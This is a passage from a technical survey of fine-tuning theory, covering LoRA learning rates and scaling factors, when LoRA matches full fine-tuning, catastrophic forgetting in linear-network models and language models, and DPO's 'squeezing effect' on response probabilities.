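The ratio also depends on the optimizer. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) adapts Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the strength of an update across directions, to the product $BA$. With this optimizer, LoRA and full training had the same best learning rate in tiny models trained on Shakespeare, across widths, depths and every tested rank from 2 to 32. At rank 2, LoRA's loss was still much worse than full training's (2.16 against 1.79).

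### Separate rates and the scaling factor

The wide-network analysis of LoRA began with a different recommendation. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, studied a rank-1 adapter on a linear model with one output, $f=(w^*+ba^\top)x$, where $b$ is a single number and $a$ has $n$ entries. With $\chi$ again the output derivative, one SGD step changes the output by

$$\Delta f=-\eta\chi\, b^2\|x\|^2-\eta\chi\,(a^\top x)^2+\eta^2\chi^2\,b\,(a^\top x)\,\|x\|^2$$

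This is the two-weight network with one of its weights replaced by a list. The first term comes from training $a$ and contains $\|x\|^2$, which is about $n$, while the second comes from training $b$ and does not. Hayou and colleagues prove that no shared learning rate can keep both terms at a constant size as the width grows, but separate rates can if the rate for $a$ scales as $1/n$ and the rate for $b$ stays constant. They therefore train $B$ at a fixed multiple of the rate for $A$, and report 1 to 2% better performance and up to twice the speed.

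*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) recommends one shared rate but a much larger $\alpha$. It confirms the tenfold ratio on a 1-billion-weight Llama 3 model at $\alpha=16$. As $\alpha$ increased, both the best learning rate and the lowest achievable loss fell. At the usual rate for full fine-tuning, the best $\alpha$ was roughly $256\sqrt r$, or 1,024 at rank 16. This suggests that LoRA needs a high learning rate only because people choose a small $\alpha$.

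The paper derives the square root by matching curvature. If the entries of $A$ have variance $1/n$, the average curvature of the loss at the start of training is $\alpha^2/(rn)$ times as large under LoRA as under full fine-tuning. The two are equal when $\alpha=\sqrt{rn}$. At a width of 4,096 this is $64\sqrt r$, so the theory correctly predicts how $\alpha$ depends on rank, but its value for $\alpha$ is too low by a factor of four. The paper suggests that stability depends on the largest curvature, not the average.

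The square-root result contradicts the theory of Chen and colleagues. In their formula, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ cancels the rank at any learning rate, so the best $\alpha$ at a fixed learning rate should be the same for every rank. Their experiments combined small values of $\alpha$ with high learning rates, so rank-independence may not extend to the large values and low learning rate that produced this result.

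Raising $\alpha$ and lowering the learning rates can be equivalent to using LoRA+. Adam's updates don't depend on the overall scale of the gradient, and Thinking Machines use this to show that some changes to LoRA's settings cancel exactly. Multiplying $\alpha$ by 64 and dividing both learning rates by 8 therefore has the same effect as keeping $\alpha$, dividing the rate for $A$ by 8 and multiplying the rate for $B$ by 8, which is LoRA+ with a ratio of 64. This calculation leaves out weight decay and the small constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.

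The benefit shrinks when the alternatives are also tuned carefully. On Llama-2-7B at rank 16, LoRA with the learning rate used for full fine-tuning averaged 29.4 across math, programming and commonsense tests. Tuning only the learning rate raised this to 40.2, and tuning only $\alpha$ raised it to 41.5. At rank 128, tuning the learning rate gave 42.7 and tuning $\alpha$ gave 44.9, compared with 44.6 for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines could not improve on the standard settings in their experiments. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that several LoRA variants reach similar peak scores once each has a well-tuned learning rate.

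### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

If full fine-tuning with SGD stays in the linear regime, the projection theorem of Malladi and colleagues implies that LoRA gives nearly the same result at a large enough rank. For one layer and two inputs with values $z$ and $z'$, the kernel of full fine-tuning is $(g\cdot g')(z\cdot z')$. When LoRA starts with $B=0$, only $B$ has a nonzero gradient, and the kernel is

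$$\tilde\alpha^2\,(g\cdot g')\,(Az\cdot Az')$$

The random matrix $A$ projects each input down to $r$ numbers. Apart from a constant factor, a random projection changes the inner product of two vectors by about $1/\sqrt r$ of the product of their lengths. This error is about 3% at rank 1,024, 25% at rank 16 and 100% at rank 1. The rank has to grow with the logarithm of $N$ for the kernels to agree on every pair of $N$ examples.

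LoRA and full fine-tuning perform almost equally on modest amounts of data. In Thinking Machines' experiments on instruction following and reasoning, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar learning curves. O'Neill's group found a small but consistent difference with 5,000 training examples. LoRA never reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning in 72 matched comparisons, though it achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. At standard settings, the average gap narrowed from 0.008 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.003 in the 32-billion-weight model.

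The theorem is a doubtful explanation for this near-equality. If projection error limited LoRA, low ranks should do worse from the first steps, when the kernel describes training best. But Thinking Machines observed that all ranks perform alike at first and the lower ones do worse later. The projection errors may partly cancel, because a large model has hundreds of LoRA pairs, each with its own random $A$. Full fine-tuning also often leaves the linear regime, as the tests on RoBERTa showed.

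The kernel does help explain which layers LoRA should be applied to. LoRA was originally applied only to the attention layers, but Thinking Machines found that this performs worse than applying it to the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only LoRA with 250 million trainable weights did worse than feed-forward LoRA with 240 million. Thinking Machines points out that layers with more weights contribute more to the kernel, so leaving them out should change the kernel most. This explanation came after the result, and it accounts only for the direction of the effect, not its size.

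LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once the data exceed its capacity. According to Thinking Machines, it then learns more slowly rather than hitting a floor, and the slowdown starts later at higher ranks. As a rough guide, the *LoRA Primer* suggests using at least as many LoRA weights as there are response tokens in the training data. A rank-32 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has nearly 90 million weights.

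Other groups found similar shortfalls. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* compares rank-8 LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, using Adam for both. On programming, LoRA scored 27.9% after training on 100,000 examples, while full fine-tuning scored 35.6%. LoRA scored only 2 points lower on math and about the same on commonsense questions. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports that when trained on 350,000 long reasoning traces, even LoRA with rank 256 and a large $\alpha$ averaged 42.8, compared with 44.1 for full fine-tuning.

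On a subset of 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that loss rises more with batch size for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, and that this gap is about the same at every rank. Two methods with the same fixed kernel would respond identically to batch size. The gap probably arises because LoRA trains the product of $A$ and $B$, which makes training nonlinear in a way the kernel leaves out. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap may matter little in practice.

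Models with equal scores can also have different weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B makes changes of far higher rank than a typical LoRA addition. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared models that had learned a task equally well. LoRA had added strong new directions to the weight matrices, nearly perpendicular to all the main directions of the pretrained ones, while full fine-tuning had mostly kept the pretrained directions. The kernel theorem concerns only outputs on the task, so it does not rule out such differences, but they show that LoRA is not simply a more efficient way to reach the same weights.

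### Why rank 1 can be enough for reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on two sets of math problems and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, where the projection theorem guarantees almost nothing. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 500 problems and also report comparable peak rewards for ranks from 1 to 256.

Thinking Machines say they anticipated the result by counting bits of information. In the policy-gradient methods they used, the model writes a complete answer, called an episode, and receives a reward. The update is a direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely, multiplied by the *advantage*, a number that measures how much better the reward was than average. The direction depends only on the model and its answer, so only the advantage carries information about the rewards. If the advantage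 can take $m$ distinguishable values, an episode supplies at most $\log_2 m$ bits, or one bit when there are two values.

Their run on one of the sets used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so at 1 bit per episode it could supply roughly 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million weights in this model. Earlier work on synthetic data found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, which would give the adapter room for about 6 million bits. Supervised fine-tuning supplies up to about 1 bit per token, which explains why it can exceed a small adapter's capacity.

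The argument shows that rank 1 has enough capacity, but not that a rank-1 change can express a good solution or that training will find one. Thinking Machines published the argument together with the experiments, so outsiders cannot verify which came first. But the company also predicts that LoRA can reproduce the results of a much larger run, in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning on 5.3 million episodes. It predicts this because, by the same count, the episodes supply 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of weights in a low-rank adapter.

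## Linear networks and the loss of pretrained abilities

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Much of the damage seems to come from changes in the network's internal features, which the linearized model holds fixed. In linear networks, features change during training and theorists can still solve the training equations, so they have used these networks to predict which kinds of fine-tuning do the most harm.

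### Features that change only where there is data

To adapt a pretrained image network to new classes, developers usually attach an output layer with random weights and train the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, blame the random layer for poor accuracy on unfamiliar data. They study a network with two linear layers,

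$$f(x)=v^\top Bx$$

where the pretrained matrix $B$ turns the input into features and the new output layer $v$ combines them.

For example, a network with two inputs and a single feature computes $f=v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, with $b_1=b_2=1$ after pretraining. The correct output is $2(x_1+x_2)$, so the pretrained feature is perfect and the network only has to learn $v=2$. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2. Training $v$ alone brings it to 2, which makes the network correct on every input.

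Suppose we train all three weights, starting from $v=0$. The gradient for $b_2$ is zero because $x_2$ is zero in the training data. The other two weights grow together, keeping $b_1^2-v^2$ at 1, until their product is 2, at $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. The network then gets the training example right but outputs 1.25 on the input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 2. Stopping early would make this error larger, because $v$ is below 1.25 until the end. Starting from $v=2$ avoids the problem, since the error is then zero and no weight moves.

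Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. The test error stays above a positive bound throughout training if the pretrained features are good, the output layer starts far from its best value, and the test data contain directions missing from the training data. They propose training the output layer first and then the whole network. They prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case there is nothing left to learn in the second stage. For imperfect features, they could not prove an upper bound on the error.

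They tested the predictions on ten shifts between training and test images, using a ResNet-50 for most datasets and a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet. In one dataset, DomainNet, the network trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects. Another, CIFAR-10.1, resembles its training set as closely as possible. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| What is trained | Familiar data, average | Shifted data, average | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
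|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Output layer, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Training only the output layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. As the theory predicts, the exceptions were the two datasets that most resemble their training data, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Early stopping did not close the gap. Even when Kumar's group used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the output layer.

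The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. In the linear network, fine-tuning does not change features in directions missing from the training data. But when a ResNet was fine-tuned on animal photographs, the features of shifted images moved by 0.0167 on average, 89% as much as those of familiar images (0.0188). The linear model therefore describes a ResNet poorly on this point, probably because a nonlinear network uses many of the same weights for both kinds of image. Training the output layer first reduced both movements to about 0.001, which fits the theory much better.

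Practitioners had used the two-stage method before, but not to improve accuracy on shifted data. The prediction that it would do so was new, although it appeared in the same paper as its test. The prediction is barely relevant to instruction tuning, which needs no new output layer.

### The size of the output layer

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers by using the NTK. For a network with one output, let $\phi(x)$ be its features, $v$ its output layer and $K_\phi$ the kernel of the features. With $\chi$ again the output derivative, one step of SGD on an example $x'$ gives

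$$\Delta\phi(x)=-\eta\chi\,K_\phi(x,x')\,v$$

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\chi\,\big[\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')+1+v^\top K_\phi(x,x')\,v\big]$$

Doubling $v$ doubles the change in the features but quadruples the last term, which is the change in output that comes through them. If that term dominates, the features need to move only about half as far to produce a given change in output. Training the output layer first should therefore protect the features in two ways, by reducing the remaining error and by increasing $v$. In their linear theory, Kumar's group had attributed the protection only to better starting predictions.

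Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa-base. On RTE, when the output layer was trained first, its norm (the overall size of its weights) rose from 0.78 to 31. Their measure of feature change was 21.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 after the two-stage method. They also rescaled the output layer by hand before fine-tuning, then measured how much the features changed on film reviews, a kind of text absent from the training data. Larger norms almost always led to smaller feature changes, which is good evidence that the norm itself matters.

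A large norm also makes a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 64 percentage points with the two-stage method and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a suitable constant after training reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points.

The derivation assumes the linear regime and a single pass through the data. The kernel experiments on customer reviews showed that RoBERTa with a new output layer often leaves that regime, even when the layer is trained first. The formulas may still give the right direction because they correctly describe each small step at the weights where it starts.

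### Longer pretraining, easier damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining data can make a fine-tuned model worse, even though it normally improves the base model, an effect they named *catastrophic overtraining*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Its overall performance after fine-tuning matched that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

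Their explanation uses a linear network $W_1W_2$ that learns a $d$ by $d$ matrix. The matrix has $d$ singular values, $\sigma_1>\sigma_2>\dots$, which measure the strengths of its independent components. If the weights start small, the network learns the components one after another, from strongest to weakest. Component $n$ adds $\sigma_n^2$ to the loss until the network learns it.

Later weight changes can also damage learned components. In the two-weight network $f=abx$, a component of strength $\sigma$ has weights $a=b=\sqrt\sigma$. Adding a small $\epsilon$ to both weights changes their product by about $2\sqrt\sigma\,\epsilon$. If the component is unlearned and both weights are zero, the same addition changes the product by only $\epsilon^2$.

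In the full network, adding random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight increases the expected loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ for each learned component, plus a constant. The net effect of learning component $n$ on the loss of the noisy network is then

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, learning a component helps the noisy network only if the component is stronger than 0.5. The network learns the weaker components last during pretraining, so after some point further pretraining makes the noisy network worse.

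Fine-tuning replaces the random noise with a new target. Springer's group assume that the new task has the same components with different strengths $\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}$. A component not learned in pretraining has zero weights, so it receives no gradient and stays at zero. A learned component moves to its new strength, which adds $(\sigma_n^{\text{ft}}-\sigma_n)^2$ to the pretraining loss. Longer pretraining therefore always exposes more components to damage. But the damage exceeds the original benefit of $\sigma_n^2$ only if the new strength is more than double the old one. The theorem that overtraining is "inevitable" relies on a condition of this kind, and it is hard to say whether real fine-tuning data meet it.

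The linear network also does not explain part of the original finding. In this network, fine-tuning can adjust only components that pretraining has already learned, so longer pretraining should always improve performance on the fine-tuned task, provided fine-tuning runs to completion. But after longer pretraining, OLMo-1B also became worse at the fine-tuned task.

The theory explains the observation on OLMo after the fact, but Springer and colleagues checked its central claim in new experiments. They pretrained networks of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise or fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate. In both cases the damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Tuning the learning rate for each model removed the decline on some tasks but not others.

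A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence against the effect in larger models, because the model was trained on at most about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

### Tokens or learning rate?

Springer's group acknowledge a flaw in their OLMo comparison. The checkpoints come from a single training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later checkpoint had seen more tokens and also trained at a lower rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate causes much of the harm.

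The argument concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Gradient descent is unstable if the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. In the one-weight example with loss $(w-3)^2$, the curvature is 2, so training diverges at any rate above 1. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches $2/\eta$, and lowering $\eta$ raises that limit. A model whose pretraining ended at a low learning rate can therefore be sharper, and a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage to a sharper model.

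SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B make it possible to separate the explanations, because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and reduced it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated each model's sharpness by adding noise to its weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. The estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

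The linear network of Springer's group predicts the wrong pattern here, since its sensitivity should rise as long as pretraining adds components. Their theory probably fails because it assumes infinitely small pretraining steps, which prevent the learning rate from limiting sharpness. But the learning rate does not easily explain all the results. Springer's group reduced it to zero in all their small pretraining runs, and the models trained on more tokens were still easier to damage. Rofin's group conclude that token count alone is not the cause, but concede that their evidence for the role of the falling learning rate is partly correlational.

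Forgetting also depends on the learning rate of fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion weights each and found that, among runs with the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had forgotten more. Along each step in OLMo-1B, the features rotated roughly in proportion to the step size, but the loss fell less than proportionally. The one-weight example shows why. From $w=2$, a rate of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.36. A rate of 0.8 moves it eight times as far but lowers the loss by only 0.64, because the step overshoots the target.

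They reproduced the forgetting in a diagonal linear network, which is many copies of the two-weight network side by side:

$$f(x)=\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$$

Each product $u_iv_i$ is one feature. The pretrained network and the new task used different but overlapping sets of features, and there were too few training examples to determine all the weights. Small and large steps fitted the new task equally well, but small steps kept most of the old features, while large steps erased many that the new task did not need. This agrees in direction with the language-model results, but it gives no way to calculate how much a real model will forget.

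### Keeping the ability to learn from a prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Fine-tuning it to do one task without examples can weaken this ability. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studies this problem in a single layer of linear attention. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. Linear attention leaves out the function that normally turns these strengths into proportions. The output still depends nonlinearly on the input, because the layer multiplies tokens with each other.

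Each prompt contains $n$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$. The answers follow a rule $y=\theta\cdot x$ plus noise, and $\theta$ changes from prompt to prompt. After pretraining on long prompts, the model predicts approximately

$$\hat y=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The average in brackets approaches $\Sigma\theta$ as examples accumulate, so the prediction approaches the correct $\theta\cdot x$. Without examples, the model knows nothing about $\theta$ and outputs zero.

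Fine-tuning then trains the model on one rule, $\theta_0$, using prompts without examples. If every weight may change, the optimal solutions that Lee and colleagues derive store $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and spread attention equally over all tokens. This works perfectly when the prompt contains only the new input. Adding examples makes the model worse, even at $\theta_0$, because the layer averages over them too. With $n$ examples, the contribution of the new input shrinks as $1/(n+1)$, which moves the prediction toward zero as $n$ grows.

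If fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, the attention pattern that compares inputs stays intact. The weight applied to the examples' answers also stays the same, because the fine-tuning prompts contain no answers and so its gradient is zero. The model learns $\theta_0$ slightly less well but keeps nearly all of its in-context learning ability. The table shows the error the formulas give for five-dimensional inputs, excluding unavoidable noise and scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

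| Model | New rule, no examples | New rule, many examples | Opposite rule, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix only, also trained with examples | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Linear attention models trained on artificial data matched these predictions. Lee's group then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer humanities questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with no examples in the prompt. They tested the model on humanities and science questions, both with no examples and with seven.

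The results followed the predicted pattern. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy on prompts without examples but lowered it on prompts with examples. Training only the value matrices achieved similar accuracy without examples and preserved accuracy with them. Adding examples to the fine-tuning data improved results further on humanities but worsened them on science.

Other researchers had reported that fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning, so the only new prediction was that training just the value matrices would have an advantage. The test confirms the direction of this effect but doesn't isolate the mechanism. Training only the value matrices changes far fewer weights, which might reduce forgetting regardless of which weights are trained, as it often does with LoRA. A better control would train an equally small set of other weights. MMLU is also an imperfect test because its examples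 mostly show the model how to answer, while in the theory they are the only source of information about the task. A word-counting task is closer to the theory, since the base model was near chance on it without examples. With seven examples, the value-matrix model did only slightly better on this task than the fully fine-tuned one.

### Why reinforcement learning seemed to forget less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for math, chemistry and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter model for a robot task. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had damaged older abilities much less.

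To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task on which they could train a network to completion many times. A small three-layer network first learned to recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Fine-tuning then taught it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The network is nonlinear, and they observed its behavior in experiments instead of deriving it mathematically.

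They tried many measures of change and found that one predicted forgetting best. It was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

They averaged it over inputs from the new task only, so computing it requires no data about the old abilities. In the toy task, a quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Changes in the weights explained 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the internal features explained 52 to 55%.

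Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the original model gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" 10%, and the odd digits 40% in total. If training rewards any even answer, the probabilities of "4" and "8" rise in proportion to their original values, to about 83% and 17%. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even image "8" moves the model much further, though both trained models always give a correct, even answer. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with a yes-or-no reward finds the correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original.

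The proof requires a convex family of policies, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the family is also in it, but real networks do not form such a family. The proof also minimizes $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the reverse of the divergence in the forgetting law. This mismatch seems minor, because $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ explained 93% of the variation in the toy task.

Shenfeld's group found stronger evidence by calculating which correct labels would keep the divergence smallest, then using them for supervised fine-tuning. As they had predicted, the network forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. In the toy task, forgetting therefore depends more on which answers a model learns to give than on the training algorithm.

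In language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. The researchers had first seen the difference between the two methods in large models and designed the toy task to reproduce it, so the toy task did not predict that difference. The KL law is closer to a real prediction, because it came from the toy experiments and might not have held in language models.

Two later theoretical models give compatible results. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) solves a linear model that outputs a single token. Even if every training answer is correct, supervised fine-tuning also fits the style of the answers, such as a preference for one of two synonyms. This can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Exact reinforcement learning rewards both synonyms equally, so it avoids this shift if the model starts with no preference between them.

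*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in an idealized setting that supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the demonstrated strategies, while reinforcement learning reinforces every strategy that works. Demonstrations should therefore do less harm when they resemble what the model would already do. Consistent with this, demonstrations from a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen3 model.

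However, theory did not settle in advance which method would forget more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) points out that a standard argument predicts the opposite result, that reinforcement learning forgets more, because its objective concentrates on one good type of answer and abandons the others. In simulations with bell curves, supervised learning forgot less when the initial distribution had a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgot less when it had several, which arguably resembles a language model more closely. Someone who did not already know the experimental result could easily have chosen the wrong toy model.

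### Later tests of the explanation

The learning rate may account for much of the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated several published comparisons with different settings for supervised fine-tuning. When they taught Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.0 percentage point but preserved 9.3 points on older abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning with gentler settings matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting.

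They blame the usual practice of choosing settings only by performance on the new task. Shenfeld's group instead trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs, but their range of settings may have missed the gentlest ones.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) separates the two factors more cleanly. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions on text generated by either the student or another model. Average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at a low learning rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at a high one, even when the student generated the text. At equal learning rates, text from another model led to slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison.

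These results contradict the claim that a model forgets less because it learns from its own answers. They are consistent with the KL law, because a lower learning rate may also keep the divergence small. Direct tests of the law have given conflicting results. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-weight math model produced both the largest divergence and the most forgetting. But in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less despite its larger divergence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) finds that divergence tracks forgetting for evolution strategies, which train by trying random changes to the weights, but not for reinforcement learning.

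If divergence on the new task causes forgetting, penalizing that divergence during training should reduce forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which learned invented news from 5,000 short articles.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
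| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 |
| With a lower learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |

The penalty recovered only about a quarter of the lost instruction following and an eighth of the lost math ability. Lowering the learning rate recovered about three quarters of the instruction following and four fifths of the math ability, though the model also learned fewer of the new facts. A stronger penalty might have done better, and the same penalty prevented most of the forgetting in a smaller Qwen model. Across training methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was moderately positive on the news articles and often negative on a set of biomedical documents, but each setting had only six data points. The divergence takes little compute to measure and may be a useful warning sign, but so far it has predicted forgetting much less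 reliably in language models than in the toy task.

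## One-step influence and falling probabilities in preference training

Fine-tuning can lower the probability of the responses that developers want from a model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap between their probabilities. Often both responses become less likely, so probability must be moving to responses outside the pair. Theorists have tried to work out where it goes by analyzing one training step at a time. This requires much weaker assumptions than solving a whole training run, but it gives weaker predictions.

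### How training on one example changes another

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how one SGD step on an example $x'$ with correct token $y$ changes the log-probabilities on another input $x$. The derivation is the same as for the NTK, with a softmax at the end:

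$$\Delta\log\pi(x)\approx-\eta\,A(x)\,K(x,x')\,G(x',y)$$

$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. For cross-entropy, it equals the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The step therefore raises the correct token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

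$K$ is the NTK between the two inputs, with one entry for every pair of logits. It determines how much of the push on $x'$ reaches $x$.

$A$ comes from the softmax. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. For example, if a step raises all the logits by 3, the probabilities stay the same.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. Images of 4 and 9 look alike, so the kernel between them is large, and training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" on images of 9. After many steps, a small image network gave noticeably more probability to "4" on images of 9, and to "9" on images of 4, than to most other wrong labels.

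In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model predicts each token of a given response from the tokens before it, so every position is a separate prediction. The change in the prediction at one position is the sum of the influences from all positions in the training response. This sum takes a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the decomposition to study why models refuse harmless requests, follows only the first token of each response.

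The formula uses the kernel at the current weights, so it holds for any small enough step, even while the network is learning features. Adding up many steps requires an assumption about how the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others is fairly stable, even if the kernel as a whole grows. This is weaker than kernel regression's requirement that the kernel's values stay fixed, but it is enough to predict which responses gain or lose probability, and in what order. They don't predict the size of the changes.

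They checked the assumption directly on the digit network. The size of the kernel changed a lot during training, but the ranking of digits by influence was mostly stable after the early epochs. For language models, the full kernel took too much compute to calculate, so they divided the observed change in log-probabilities by the sizes of $A$ and $G$. This gives a lower bound on the size of the kernel, and the bound was also fairly stable during training. This is weaker evidence, because the kernel could change while its lower bound stays the same.

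### The squeezing effect

Let $y^+$ be the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_0$ the model before DPO. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. If the chosen response loses 2 log units and the rejected one loses 10, the loss falls as much as if the chosen response had gained 8 and the rejected one had stayed the same.

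Each step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. Ren and Sutherland study the downward push alone, in a classifier with fixed features and a trainable output layer. Pushing down answer $y$ with step size $s$ reverses the usual cross-entropy step, so the logits change by

$$\Delta z_y=-s(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_i=s\,\pi_i\ \text{ for every other answer } i$$

Suppose that there are four possible responses and one step of size 1 pushes down the least likely.

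| Response | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.803 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.139 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.056 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The step lowers D's probability as intended, but that probability was already near zero. A gains 0.103, and about 0.095 of this comes from B and C, which the step was not supposed to affect. The logits of B and C rise, but A's rises so much more that their probabilities fall. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

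For a very small step, the relative change in the probability of any response other than the rejected one is

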